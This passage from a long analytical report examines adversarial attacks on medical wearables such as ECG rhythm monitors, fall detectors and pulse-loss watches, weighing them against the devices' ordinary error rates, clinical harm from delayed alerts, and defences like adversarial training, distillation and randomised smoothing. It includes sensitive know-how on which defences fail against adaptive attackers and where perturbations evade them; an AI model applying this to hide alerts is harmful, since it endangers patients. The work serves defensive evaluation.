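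As with the iRhythm cases, it is hard to tell whether the fault contributed to the two deaths, and here there is even less information. The public notices don't give the patients' diagnoses, the rhythms that went unreviewed or the time between a missed event and a death. People who need a heart monitor are more likely than most to die of heart disease, so some would have died during those two years even if the service had worked perfectly. Showing that the fault caused harm would require comparing affected patients with similar patients whose events the technicians did review, and the notices include no such comparison. The FDA notes that the service is not meant for patients whose arrhythmias are dangerous enough to need monitoring in hospital, which should have kept the number of deaths down.

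The Philips case is a useful comparison for attacks on the classifier. The recall entry lists a single copy of the software, which served customers throughout the United States, so one disabled step could affect all of them. To hide the same events with adversarial examples, an attacker would have had to perturb each patient's signal separately, or find a universal perturbation and get it into thousands of devices. The problem also took two years to come to light. When an event is missed, the doctor receives no message, just as with a healthy patient.

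### How often fall detectors fail by themselves

An attack does harm only to the extent that it makes a monitor perform worse than it already does, and fall detectors perform much worse in daily life than in the laboratory. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà et al., 2012) tested 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average, and the best detected 83%. Over a day of ordinary activity by three people, the algorithms produced between 3 and 85 false alarms.

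These were older threshold rules, and 29 falls is a small number, so a current watch with a learned classifier may well do better. But Villa and Casilari reported their 96.7% sensitivity for acted falls, and it would probably be lower for real ones. The volunteers in such tests are mostly young and usually drop onto a mat in one movement. An older person may slide down a wall, or grab a table and go down in stages, which makes the impact weaker and the signal less typical.

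Finished products can also perform poorly. In *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, Lipsitz and colleagues (2016) had residents wear a commercial-style detector in daily life. It detected 17 of the 89 falls that staff recorded, or about one in five, and most of its alerts were false. Nursing-home residents are frailer than most people who buy a smartwatch, and many of their falls are slow slips from a bed or chair, so this result is probably near the low end of the range for detector performance.

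False alarms far outnumber real falls because falls are rare. Someone who falls once a year and wears a detector that gives three false alarms a day will get about 1,100 false alarms for each real fall, before any stillness check or countdown removes some of them.

Some false alarms still get through to emergency services. Richtel's *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (New York Times, February 2023) described dispatch centres in American ski regions receiving dozens of accidental automatic calls a week. The car crash detection that Apple had recently added to its phones and watches was registering skiers' tumbles and sudden stops as collisions. The skiers often didn't notice the countdown under their winter clothes, and dispatchers had to check on each of them. Crash detection uses a different classifier from fall detection, but its calls reach dispatchers in much the same way.

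Even rare errors add up when many people wear a device. If a million wearers each failed to cancel one false alarm a year, emergency services would together receive about 2,700 unnecessary calls a day. An attacker trying to overload a dispatch centre would add to the false alarms that dispatchers already handle, but would need many compromised devices in one area to make much difference.

### How often rhythm monitors fail by themselves

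Rhythm monitors have performed better. In the largest test in daily life, *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues followed 419,297 Apple Watch wearers. About 0.5% received an irregular-pulse notification over roughly four months. The researchers posted ECG patches to people who had been notified, and 34% of the 450 who returned a usable recording had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch. The other 66% were not all false alarms, because fibrillation comes and goes and the patch usually arrived a week or two after the notification. When the watch sent another notification while the patch was recording, the patch confirmed fibrillation 84% of the time.

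The study provides evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed events. People who received no notification got no patch, so nobody knows how many of them had fibrillation that the watch missed. The study also used the classifier that Apple replaced in 2021.

Continuous monitors are easier to check for missed events because a second recorder can run alongside them. When Rantula and colleagues tested a chest strap in hospital, patients really were in fibrillation or flutter for 99.5% of the time that the network labelled as one of these rhythms. That figure is high partly because all the patients had come to hospital with one of the two rhythms, which took up almost half of the recording. If the network monitored somebody who spent 1% of the time in fibrillation or flutter, and made errors at the same rate, only about 67% of the time it flagged would be genuine.

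Most of the network's false detections came from noise. It wrongly flagged just over an hour of signal as fibrillation, and all but about four minutes of that was too poor for a physician to read. It also rejected as unreadable nearly five hours of genuine fibrillation that the physician could interpret. The patients were in hospital, and both errors would probably be more common in people moving around at home, who would produce more noise.

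When the network missed flutter, it usually gave a wrong label rather than marking the signal unreadable. Of the 24 hours of flutter, it labelled 10.2 as neither rhythm and only 0.4 as unreadable. A patient in flutter could therefore get a clean record for much of the day even if nobody tampered with the device. The team had trained the network on recordings from several electrodes and had to copy the strap's single signal into all three of the network's input channels, which may explain some of the errors.

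### Why a missed alert is poor evidence of tampering

These error rates also determine how much an investigator can learn from a missed event. Suppose an attack always works, so that a monitor under attack misses every event. By Bayes' rule,

odds of tampering after a miss = odds before × 1 / (ordinary miss rate).

If a fall detector ordinarily misses 43% of falls, as the average algorithm tested by Bagalà and colleagues did, a missed fall multiplies the odds that the wearer is under attack by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If one wearer in 10,000 were under attack, a missed fall would raise the probability for that wearer to about one in 4,300. No investigator would open a case on that basis. The chest strap missed only 3.8% of the hours of fibrillation, so a missed hour would multiply the odds by about 26, compared with about 2.3 for a missed hour of flutter.

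Tampering is easier to notice on a more accurate monitor because the device makes fewer mistakes of its own that could be confused with it. Repeated misses are usually not independent, since a badly fitted strap or an unusual heartbeat can cause the same error every day in the same person. They are therefore weaker evidence of tampering than the same number of independent misses would be.

Official records are weak evidence for a similar reason. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must contribute to it, and patients and doctors can do so voluntarily. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that its entries can be incomplete or inaccurate and that under-reporting makes it impossible to determine how common any type of event is.

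iRhythm's reports show how slowly information can reach the database. The company learned of the two deaths on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them. The FDA received one report eleven months later and the other after more than thirteen. After the inspection, iRhythm went back through 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and sent the FDA 13 reports. The FDA objected that at least two more complaints should have been among them. Most of the million were presumably trivial, so the numbers don't give a rate of under-reporting, but they do show how few serious events a company may find in a very large pile. iRhythm had not even classed some of its automatic fault tickets as complaints, including tickets about gateways that had been out of contact for 24 hours.

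An attack would be even harder to find in such records, because somebody has to recognise it before they can report it. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (2012) searched the FDA's recall database for the words "security" and "privacy". This method suits problems that people have already identified as security problems, but a doctor whose patient died after a perturbed ECG would probably write what the iRhythm customers wrote, that the monitor had failed to report a dangerous rhythm. CISA's statements that it knows of no exploitation have the same limitation, since the agency depends on victims realising what has happened.

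Even a close look at the signal may not settle the matter, since the cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' test mistook visible perturbations for instrument noise. An investigator has a better chance if the monitor stores the original signal. The Zio AT patch did, which is how the missed episodes eventually appeared in patients' final reports. A stored original would also reveal tampering on the way to the classifier, because the two versions would differ. It would help much less against interference at the sensor, because the original recording would already contain the false signal.

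## What clinical studies say about late alerts

The harm from a missed alert depends mainly on how long the patient can wait. A person in cardiac arrest has minutes, and someone who can't get up after a fall usually has hours. Atrial fibrillation and most missed doses of medicine do their damage over weeks or years. Nobody appears to have studied patients whose help came late because of an attack on a monitor. But researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of patients whose help came late for ordinary reasons, and a hidden alert would cause the same kind of delay.

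### Cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. According to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, cell injury begins within 60 to 90 seconds, and irreversible brain damage speeds up after about four minutes unless somebody starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Chest compressions keep some blood moving. If the heart is quivering in ventricular fibrillation, a defibrillator shock can stop the quivering and let a normal beat return.

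Defibrillator shocks work less well the later they are given. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,723 Dutch patients who had a witnessed collapse in ventricular fibrillation. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of cases when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, but in 75% when it took more than 16 minutes. About half of the patients left hospital alive, and each extra minute before the shock lowered the chance of survival by a relative 6%. If that rate held throughout, a five-minute delay would reduce a 50% chance of survival to about 37%, and a ten-minute delay to 27%.

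For most of these patients, time was measured from the emergency call, but a monitor that missed the arrest would delay the call itself. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, measured the time from collapse to call in 19,081 witnessed arrests in South Korea. When the call came one minute after the collapse, bystander CPR raised the share of patients who survived without severe brain damage by 12.2 percentage points. The gain was 9.2 points when the call took two to five minutes and 3.8 points when it took longer. CPR was no less effective in relative terms after a late call, but fewer patients could still be saved. These figures should be read with some caution because the time of collapse is an estimate and, in 70% of otherwise eligible cases, the registry did not record whether a bystander gave CPR.

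Delays of a few minutes before CPR also matter. Nguyen, Spertus and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival*, compared 78,048 American patients who received CPR from a bystander. The odds of survival were 9% lower when CPR started after two to three minutes than when it started within one, and 27% lower after four to five minutes. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, analysed 553,426 cardiac arrests in Japan and found that each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving a month with good brain function by 11%.

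None of these studies assigned delays at random, and patients who get help quickly may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not adjust for. However, the studies, which cover four countries with different emergency services, agree on the direction of the effect and roughly on its size.

Apart from the Japanese figures, these results come only from witnessed arrests, but a monitor could help most when nobody sees the collapse. *Rationale and design of the BECA project*, which describes a Dutch plan for a smartwatch that would call for help, gives estimates that 29.7% to 63.4% of arrests are unwitnessed. Fewer than 5% of these patients survive.

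### Watches that detect a lost pulse

Google's Pixel Watch 3 has a feature for people who collapse alone. The FDA cleared it in February 2025 (Shi, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*). Shah and Sunshine (2025) explain in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* that the software makes three checks in sequence. It first checks for a sudden, large drop in the optical pulse signal while the wearer is still. A learned model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. Finally, the watch switches on extra lights and light sensors to rule out a weak pulse. If all three checks indicate a lost pulse, the watch prompts the wearer twice and calls emergency services after 35 seconds without a response.

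This design keeps false calls rare, but an attacker could hide an arrest by defeating any one of the three checks. To fake an arrest, the attacker would have to get past all three, and the wearer would then have to ignore both prompts. In one of Google's studies, wearers cancelled 15 of the 16 check-ins they received.

Cardiac arrests are too rare for a company to wait for them to happen to volunteers, so Google's researchers recorded patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test implanted defibrillators. They found that the signal at the wrist looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off blood to the arm, so they used tourniquets to develop the detector. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports that the watch detected about 67% of simulated arrests and made one unintended emergency call for every 21.67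 years of wear. If real arrests resemble the simulated ones, the watch would miss about one in three even without an attack. Google also warns that the watch may be unable to place the call, for instance when the phone has a weak connection.

*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different device, a wristband, in real arrests. The Dutch team put wristbands on 44 intensive-care patients before doctors withdrew life support. They refined their algorithm on 21 of these patients and tested it on the other 23. The algorithm detected all 23 arrests and raised one false alert in 172.5 hours of recording.

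This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than daily life. The patients were lying in bed, the team ran the algorithm on stored recordings, and an alert counted as correct if it came up to 15 minutes before the pulse disappeared. One false alert in 172.5 hours is about one a week. Google's much lower figure counts only the calls that remained after wearers had a chance to cancel, so the two rates are not comparable. A separate case report, *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), describes a wristband wearer who went into cardiac arrest while cycling. The pulse algorithm detected the arrest within seconds, and a fall detector confirmed the collapse.

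It is still unknown whether such devices save lives. The European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines recommend using them only in research programmes.

Shah and Sunshine estimate the possible benefit from survival rates around Seattle, which are 20% for witnessed arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones. If a watch could raise survival from unwitnessed arrests to the witnessed rate, it would save about one life for every six arrests it detected. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports that 17.5% of patients survived for 30 days when a bystander saw the collapse and gave CPR, compared with 5.0% when a bystander saw it but did not give CPR. A watch can call an ambulance but cannot give chest compressions, so for somebody who is alone it is more like the second bystander, and 5.0% is barely above Seattle's 4% for unwitnessed arrests. The comparison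 is rough because the patients came from different places, but it suggests that the benefit of the call depends heavily on how soon somebody can reach the wearer and start CPR. An attacker who blocked the call could take away no more than that benefit.

### Long lies after a fall

A long lie usually means an hour or more on the floor after a fall. Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023), in *Concept of the term long lie*, reviewed 22 studies and found that some used thresholds as short as five minutes and others had none. Estimates of how common long lies are vary accordingly. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* estimates that one in eight older people who fall have a long lie, while other estimates are closer to one in five.

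The problem is more common among the very old. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. In 143 of the 265 falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. In 40 of those 143, the person lay on the floor for an hour or more, including 26 in which they lay there for more than two hours.

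People in that position had an alarm available, such as a pendant or a bell by the bed, in 141 of the 143 falls, but used it in only 28. Some wanted to get up by themselves, and one woman feared that the responders would take her to hospital. One person had put the pendant on the bedside table while getting ready for bed, fell out of reach of it and lay there until morning. Another pressed a pendant that had stopped working after a power cut.

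An automatic detector would help some of these people, especially those too confused or badly hurt to press a button. It would not have helped the person who had taken the pendant off, unless that person wore a watch in bed.

After Fleming and Brayne adjusted for age, sex and mobility, people who had a long lie had 4.2 times the odds of a serious injury and 4.0 times the odds of a fall-related hospital admission, compared with other people who fell. The numbers were small, so the true odds ratio for injury could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 14.8. More of the people who had a long lie also moved into long-term care, but after adjustment that difference could have been due to chance.

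It is much harder to tell how far lying on the floor itself caused these outcomes. A broken hip can keep somebody on the floor, so the injury may have caused the long lie rather than the reverse. Dementia could also explain the outcomes. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie, raising the odds about eightfold, and it also makes a move into care more likely. Fleming and Brayne did not adjust the outcomes for cognitive impairment. Even a fall with a prompt rescue can be a sign of serious decline. *Falls in Older Adults Requiring Emergency Services* reported high mortality and a greater need for residential care over the next year among 3,159 Americans taken to hospital by ambulance after a fall.

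There is still good reason to think that lying on the floor does harm. A person who can't move may get cold and dehydrated, and pressure damages skin and muscle. According to *Therapy options*, most people who can't get up have only trivial injuries from the fall, so their dehydration or hypothermia is unlikely to come from the impact. Longer times on the floor are also associated with worse outcomes. Kubitza and colleagues describe one German study in which patients lay on the floor for an average of 18.8 hours and then spent 14 days in hospital, and another in which the averages were 1.9 days and 27 days. Nearly all of these patients had physical complications. However, those who lay there longer may also have been more seriously ill to begin with.

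In *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead*, Gurley and colleagues (1996) counted 387 such cases in San Francisco over 12 weeks. Paramedics found about a quarter of the people dead, and another 5% died in hospital, according to The Spokesman-Review. Two-thirds of the survivors ended up in nursing care. Gurley and colleagues thought earlier help could have prevented most of the deaths and suffering. But the study included people incapacitated by illness or drugs as well as by falls, and some of the dead may have died too quickly for any alert to save them.

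Walters and Baxter found less harm in a more recent study, *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*. They reviewed the records of 370 patients over 80 who came to a Southampton emergency department in 2021 and 2022. Damaged muscle releases the enzyme creatine kinase into the blood, where a raised level can signal a threat to the kidneys. In these patients, the level did not correlate strongly with time on the floor, and only 15 patients (4%) triggered a warning of kidney injury. Walters and Baxter conclude in the abstract that most patients with a documented long lie had a raised level, but by the abstract's own figures, 146 of the 242 patients with a test result were in the normal range. Staff had not recorded the time on the floor for 60 patients and had not tested the enzyme in 128, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

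Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients*, call the published evidence on long lies "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality inconclusive. They are analysing about 115,000 ambulance calls from Yorkshire, of which an estimated 16,000 involved a long lie, and hope to find the point at which a lie becomes harmful. The study was still under way in May 2026, according to its ISRCTN registration.

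### Atrial fibrillation and faster rhythms

Atrial fibrillation does most of its harm through strokes. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) put the increase in stroke risk at fivefold. Drugs that prevent clots can lower the risk, but patients take them for years and the benefit builds up slowly. If treatment would cut a patient's yearly risk of stroke by 3 percentage points, a day's delay in starting it would add about one chance in 12,000 of a stroke, and a month's delay about one in 400. An attacker would have to hide the rhythm for months to do much harm to one person.

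*Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (epocrates, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Clinicians reviewed the ECGs from participants' Apple Watches within 24 hours. Six months of monitoring found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group, compared with 2.3% of those who had standard care.

A six-month trial of this size could not have shown whether finding more fibrillation prevents strokes. Mishra and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, found too little evidence to recommend it for adults without symptoms. Until doctors know how much finding silent fibrillation helps patients, they can't estimate the harm from hiding it. Fibrillation sometimes needs urgent treatment, for example when it makes the heart beat dangerously fast or when a stroke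 has already begun. Such patients often have symptoms that prompt them or someone else to call for help, whatever the watch reports.

Fast rhythms from the lower chambers leave much less time. Ventricular tachycardia can turn into ventricular fibrillation, but some patients stay in tachycardia long enough for an alert to bring help. One iRhythm patient stayed in it for 32 minutes. In the Dutch registry, some patients went into ventricular fibrillation with an ambulance crew already present and received a shock within two minutes. Five seconds after the shock, 62% of them had an organised heart rhythm, compared with 28% of patients who collapsed before a crew arrived. Hiding tachycardia could therefore prevent help from arriving before the heart stops.

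### Whether alarms have been shown to help

The best evidence that alarms shorten the wait for help after a fall comes from a study by Fleming and Brayne. One or perhaps two of the 28 falls in which someone used an alarm led to a long lie, compared with 37 of the 113 in which an alarm was available but not used. The difference is large, but people who press an alarm are conscious, able to reach it and clear-headed enough to think of it, so they might have got help sooner than the others even without one.

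These were also manual alarms. No randomised trial appears to have shown that automatic fall detectors shorten the time on the floor, reduce injuries or save lives. Fleming and Brayne mention a few American studies in which call alarms seemed to reduce hospital admissions, but people had to press those alarms too.

A detected fall does not always bring quick help. Kuczawski and colleagues point out that ambulance services give low priority to falls without life-threatening symptoms. In *Re-contact rates with a UK ambulance service following paramedic referral*, crews recorded the time of the fall for 56 older patients. On average, the ambulance arrived 79 minutes after the fall, and 23 of the patients waited at least an hour. Of those 23, 78% contacted the ambulance service again within six months, compared with 61% of the others, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance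 in such a small group. The 79 minutes include any time before somebody called, so the figures don't show how much a detector could have shortened the wait.

The harm from defeating a fall detector is uncertain for the same reasons. If the detector would not have brought help sooner, hiding a fall from it does not lengthen the wait. But an attack could leave someone worse off than if they had never owned a detector, because a daughter who used to phone every evening, for example, may have stopped, trusting the watch to alert her to a fall. Nobody appears to have measured how often families do this.

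### Two illustrative calculations

Both examples use figures that are hypothetical or taken from other settings, so the results illustrate how attacks combine with ordinary errors and are not forecasts.

In the first example, a fall detector catches a share s of falls, and an attack hides a share a of those it would have caught. The share of falls it misses is then

1 − s(1 − a).

With s = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the detector catches 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of falls and misses 76%, up from 20% before the attack. The attack adds s × a, or 56 missed falls in every 100. This increase is larger for detectors that catch more falls. Against a detector that caught only 19% of falls, about the rate in the nursing-home study, the same attack would add 13.

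The second example concerns a rhythm that lasts for ten windows, with a monitor that sends an alert if it recognises the rhythm in any one of them. Suppose that an attack hides the rhythm in 74% of windows, the overall success rate of the smooth ECG perturbations. If each window were independent of the others, the attack would hide all ten with probability

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The monitor would therefore send an alert 95% of the time, though usually a little late. If the rhythm continued, the attack would hide an average of 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.8 windows before the monitor detected one, a delay of about half a minute with ten-second windows. This delay would not matter in atrial fibrillation, but at the rate in the Dutch registry, it would reduce the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 3% in relative terms.

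But windows from the same person are not independent. Suppose instead that the attack works on 99% of windows in 70% of patients and on 16% of windows in everyone else. The average success rate is still 74%, but the attack now hides all ten windows in about 63% of patients. If it either worked on all of a patient's windows or failed on all of them, it would hide every window in 74% of patients, and those patients would never get an alert.

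Researchers have not measured this correlation for attacks. For ordinary errors, Mishra and colleagues considered it large enough to affect their statistics. One of their test sets contained 173,630 windows from 105 patients, and they calculated that treating recordings, rather than patients, as independent would have made their results look about twice as precise as they were. A test of an attack should therefore report how many patients had every window hidden, as well as the average success rate per window.

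### What else has to go wrong

A missed alert harms the wearer only if the event happens while the device is under attack, nobody else notices, the wearer does not call for help, and the delay is long enough to change the outcome. Falls meet these conditions much more often than cardiac arrests do.

Edgar and colleagues put the rate of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50 to 100 cases per 100,000 people a year. Even an attack that ran for a whole year would coincide with an arrest in at most about one average person in 1,000. Roughly half of those arrests would have a witness, who could call for help whatever the watch did. A watch like Google's might catch 67% of the rest. If each detection raised the chance of survival by 16 percentage points, as Shah and Sunshine's comparison suggests, a perfect attack lasting a year would cost a life for about every

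1 / (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.16) ≈ 19,000

people attacked. The 16 points are probably too generous to the watch, which would make the true number of deaths lower. For somebody with a high risk of cardiac arrest it could be much higher, although Google advises people with existing heart conditions not to rely on the feature.

Falls are far more frequent. The 110 people in the Cambridge study fell an average of 2.4 times each in a year, and they were alone for 82% of the falls. In 37 of the 265 falls (14%), the person had an alarm but did not use it and lay on the floor for an hour or more (a "long lie"). Suppose they had all also worn the detector from the first example, that it detected those 37 falls as often as any others, and that every alert brought help within an hour. The attack would then cause about 0.56 × 37 ≈ 21 additional long lies a year among the 110 people, or roughly one for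 every five people attacked.

That is an upper estimate, since an alert does not guarantee that anybody arrives within the hour. The estimate also applies only to people in their nineties, who fall more often than younger wearers and find it harder to get up. Many of those 21 people might recover from an extra hour on the floor without lasting injury, so the harm is less clear than a death from an unanswered cardiac arrest.

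## Tests of defences

A defence that works well can fail once the attacker learns about it, so the most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that many published defences failed against a stronger attack than their inventors had tried. Only some of the tests on heart and movement signals have included an adaptive attack.

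### Training on attacked signals

In adversarial training, the best-established defence, the training program attacks the classifier while teaching it. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the most harmful perturbation within the budget, usually with PGD. E averages the resulting worst-case loss over the training windows, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimise that average. With ten PGD steps per window, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. These extra calculations happen only during training, so the finished classifier runs no slower on a watch.

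PGD may not find the worst perturbation, and the classifier may not resist kinds of perturbation that were absent from its training. Jia and Liao tested the second possibility with SCAR, their universal perturbation that imitates a heart attack. A standard model had 4.1% robustness against PGD, presumably the share of recordings it still classified correctly. Training on PGD examples gave 90.2% robustness against SCAR. Training on SCAR alone gave only 2.98% against noise attacks, slightly worse than no defence. The likely reason is that SCAR is a fixed pattern that a network can learn to ignore, whereas PGD searches for a new weakness in each recording.

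Jia and Liao do not say whether they computed a new SCAR perturbation against each defended model. If they reused the old one, the 90.2% measures resistance to a known pattern, not to an adaptive attack. They also report 90.2% as the share of successful attacks that produced a heart attack diagnosis. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

They recommend training on both kinds of example. The mixed version also scored 90.2% and classified 71.2% of unaltered recordings correctly, so it would get 288 of every 1,000 wrong without an attack. If a monitor had a sensitivity and a specificity of 71.2%, and 10 of 1,000 recordings showed a dangerous rhythm, it would miss about 3 of the 10 and raise about 285 false alarms. Few wearers would keep the monitor on, because only about one alert in 40 would be genuine.

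Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean data far more on one dataset than on another. In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) trained groups of networks and averaged their outputs. With adversarial training, accuracy on clean data fell from 80.3% to 58.4% on 12-lead hospital recordings, but only from 83.8% to 83.4% on the single-lead recordings from the 2017 competition, which are closer to what a watch records.

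Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on clean recordings and gains g points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked recordings exceeds

c / (c + g).

Against one of the smooth attacks on the 12-lead data, adversarial training raised accuracy from 23.2% to 38.0%. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 21.9 points, so attackers would have to alter about 60% of all recordings before the defence reduced the total number of errors. On the single-lead data, under a smooth attack with five times the budget that Han and colleagues used, the undefended group was 16.2% accurate and the defended group 66.7%. There the defence would reduce total errors if attackers altered more than about 1% of recordings. That is still far more tampering than anyone has documented,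 but a manufacturer might accept losing half a point of accuracy on unaltered recordings to protect against an attack.

Wiedeman and Wang also tried a less computationally demanding defence. They trained the networks in each group to rely on different features and gave them different frequency bands of the signal, so that a perturbation built for one network would be less likely to fool the others. Accuracy on clean signals did not fall on either dataset, and accuracy under the stronger smooth attack on single-lead data was 57.8%. However, every attack targeted only the first network in the group, whereas an adaptive attacker would target the average of all the networks. The results therefore show how poorly perturbations transfer within a group, but probably overstate how well the group would resist an adaptive attack.

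### When the attacker knows about the defence

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this knowledge matters. They ran the smooth attack against defended networks on the 2017 competition recordings, first with perturbations computed on an undefended network, then with new perturbations computed on each defended network itself. The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs.

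| Defence | Attack built on the undefended network | Attack built on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Penalty on unstable scores | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The gradient penalty appears to help against transferred perturbations (middle column) but provides no useful protection in the last column's test. Researchers who had tested only transferred perturbations would therefore have recommended it.

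Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the usual labels. The second learns from the first one's probabilities, such as "80% fibrillation, 15% other rhythm", and therefore also learns which rhythms resemble each other. To compute the probability of class i from the network's raw scores z, the method uses a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

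A high temperature evens out the probabilities and shrinks the gradients that an attacker needs. Adversarial distillation, the new method, adds smooth adversarial examples to the training of both networks. It worked best at T = 1, which gives the ordinary formula and does not shrink the gradients. The benefit must therefore come from the adversarial examples and the softer labels, which may be why the method still worked against an attacker who had access to the defended network.

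The method had little or no effect on accuracy on clean recordings, which was about 86% with or without it. Accuracy understates the attack's effect on the defended network, falling by 4% in relative terms while the F1 score fell by 12%. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct, and the team averaged it equally over the four classes. Performance evidently fell more on the rarer classes, which include atrial fibrillation, than on the normal rhythm.

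The absolute figures may also be too high. Shao and colleagues doubled the fibrillation recordings and copied the noisy ones several times before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of one recording could have ended up in both.

Shao and colleagues also tried the search that Lam and colleagues had designed for attackers who see only the diagnosis. A network defended with adversarial distillation classified 91.4% of the resulting recordings correctly, but Shao's team had built those recordings to fool undefended networks. The team did not run the search against the defended network because every finished recording would fool it by design, but they could have measured how much larger the changes to the recordings had to become.

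### Separating the heartbeat from the background

Jia and Liao designed *CPR* to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. It produces two descriptions of an ECG, one of the heartbeat's waves, which a mask marks out, and one of everything else, the background. During training, it swaps backgrounds between recordings and requires the description of the heartbeat to stay the same.

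On a large set of hospital recordings, CPR scored an F1 of 0.632 under the smooth attack, compared with 0.532 for an undefended network. A median filter, a standard way of cleaning up a trace, barely helped, at 0.541, and one published denoising method lowered the score to 0.384. Adversarial training did best, at 0.712, and its F1 on clean recordings was 0.795, against 0.796 without any defence. The large drop in performance on clean recordings that Wiedeman and Wang found with 12-lead data is therefore not inevitable, though these networks were trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

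The paper proves that an ideal encoder of this type is unaffected by any change outside the mask. The proof assumes the encoder is linear and does not cover changes to the heartbeat itself, where a smooth perturbation can be effective. An attacker who knew about CPR would put the perturbation there. The paper does not report whether the attack in its tests targeted CPR or the undefended network.

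The researchers also tested CPR on recordings from a different collection without retraining it. Even without an attack, F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.541, a larger drop than the smooth attack had caused on the original data. This is a strong reason for manufacturers to prioritise testing on more varied patients and devices.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. The program makes many copies of a window, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer:

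g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here f is the original classifier, and σ is the typical size of the noise added to each sample. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the standard certificate, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the leading class would win at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no perturbation smaller than

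R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a perturbation is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Because the program can only estimate p from a sample of votes, it uses a cautious lower limit, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. If it cannot establish that p is above one half, it gives no answer.

Within the radius R, the certificate covers every possible attack, including new ones and those designed with knowledge of the defence. But R is often small. With σ = 0.4 and 90% of the votes, it is 0.51. If an attacker changes all 80 values in a fall window by the same amount, the certificate holds up to 0.057 per value. For an ECG window with 9,000 samples, the limit is 0.0054 per sample. The linear example at the start moved each sample by 0.02, a total distance of 1.9, which is nearly four times the certified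 radius.

The certificate's measure of change is also poorly suited to body signals. Shifting an ECG slightly in time changes many samples around each steep spike, so the shifted recording can lie far outside the certified radius even though the rhythm is the same. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the classification is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a gentle fall for sitting down, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for any altered signal within the radius. Each certificate covers only one window of data, while an alert often depends on several.

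A large radius can be a bad sign, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an unlimited one. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing on six public datasets, including three of human movement. On one movement dataset, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the average radius from 0.23 to 2.08 and reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%. On a set of chlorine measurements with only three classes, the radius grew from 0.14 to 3.23 while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%.

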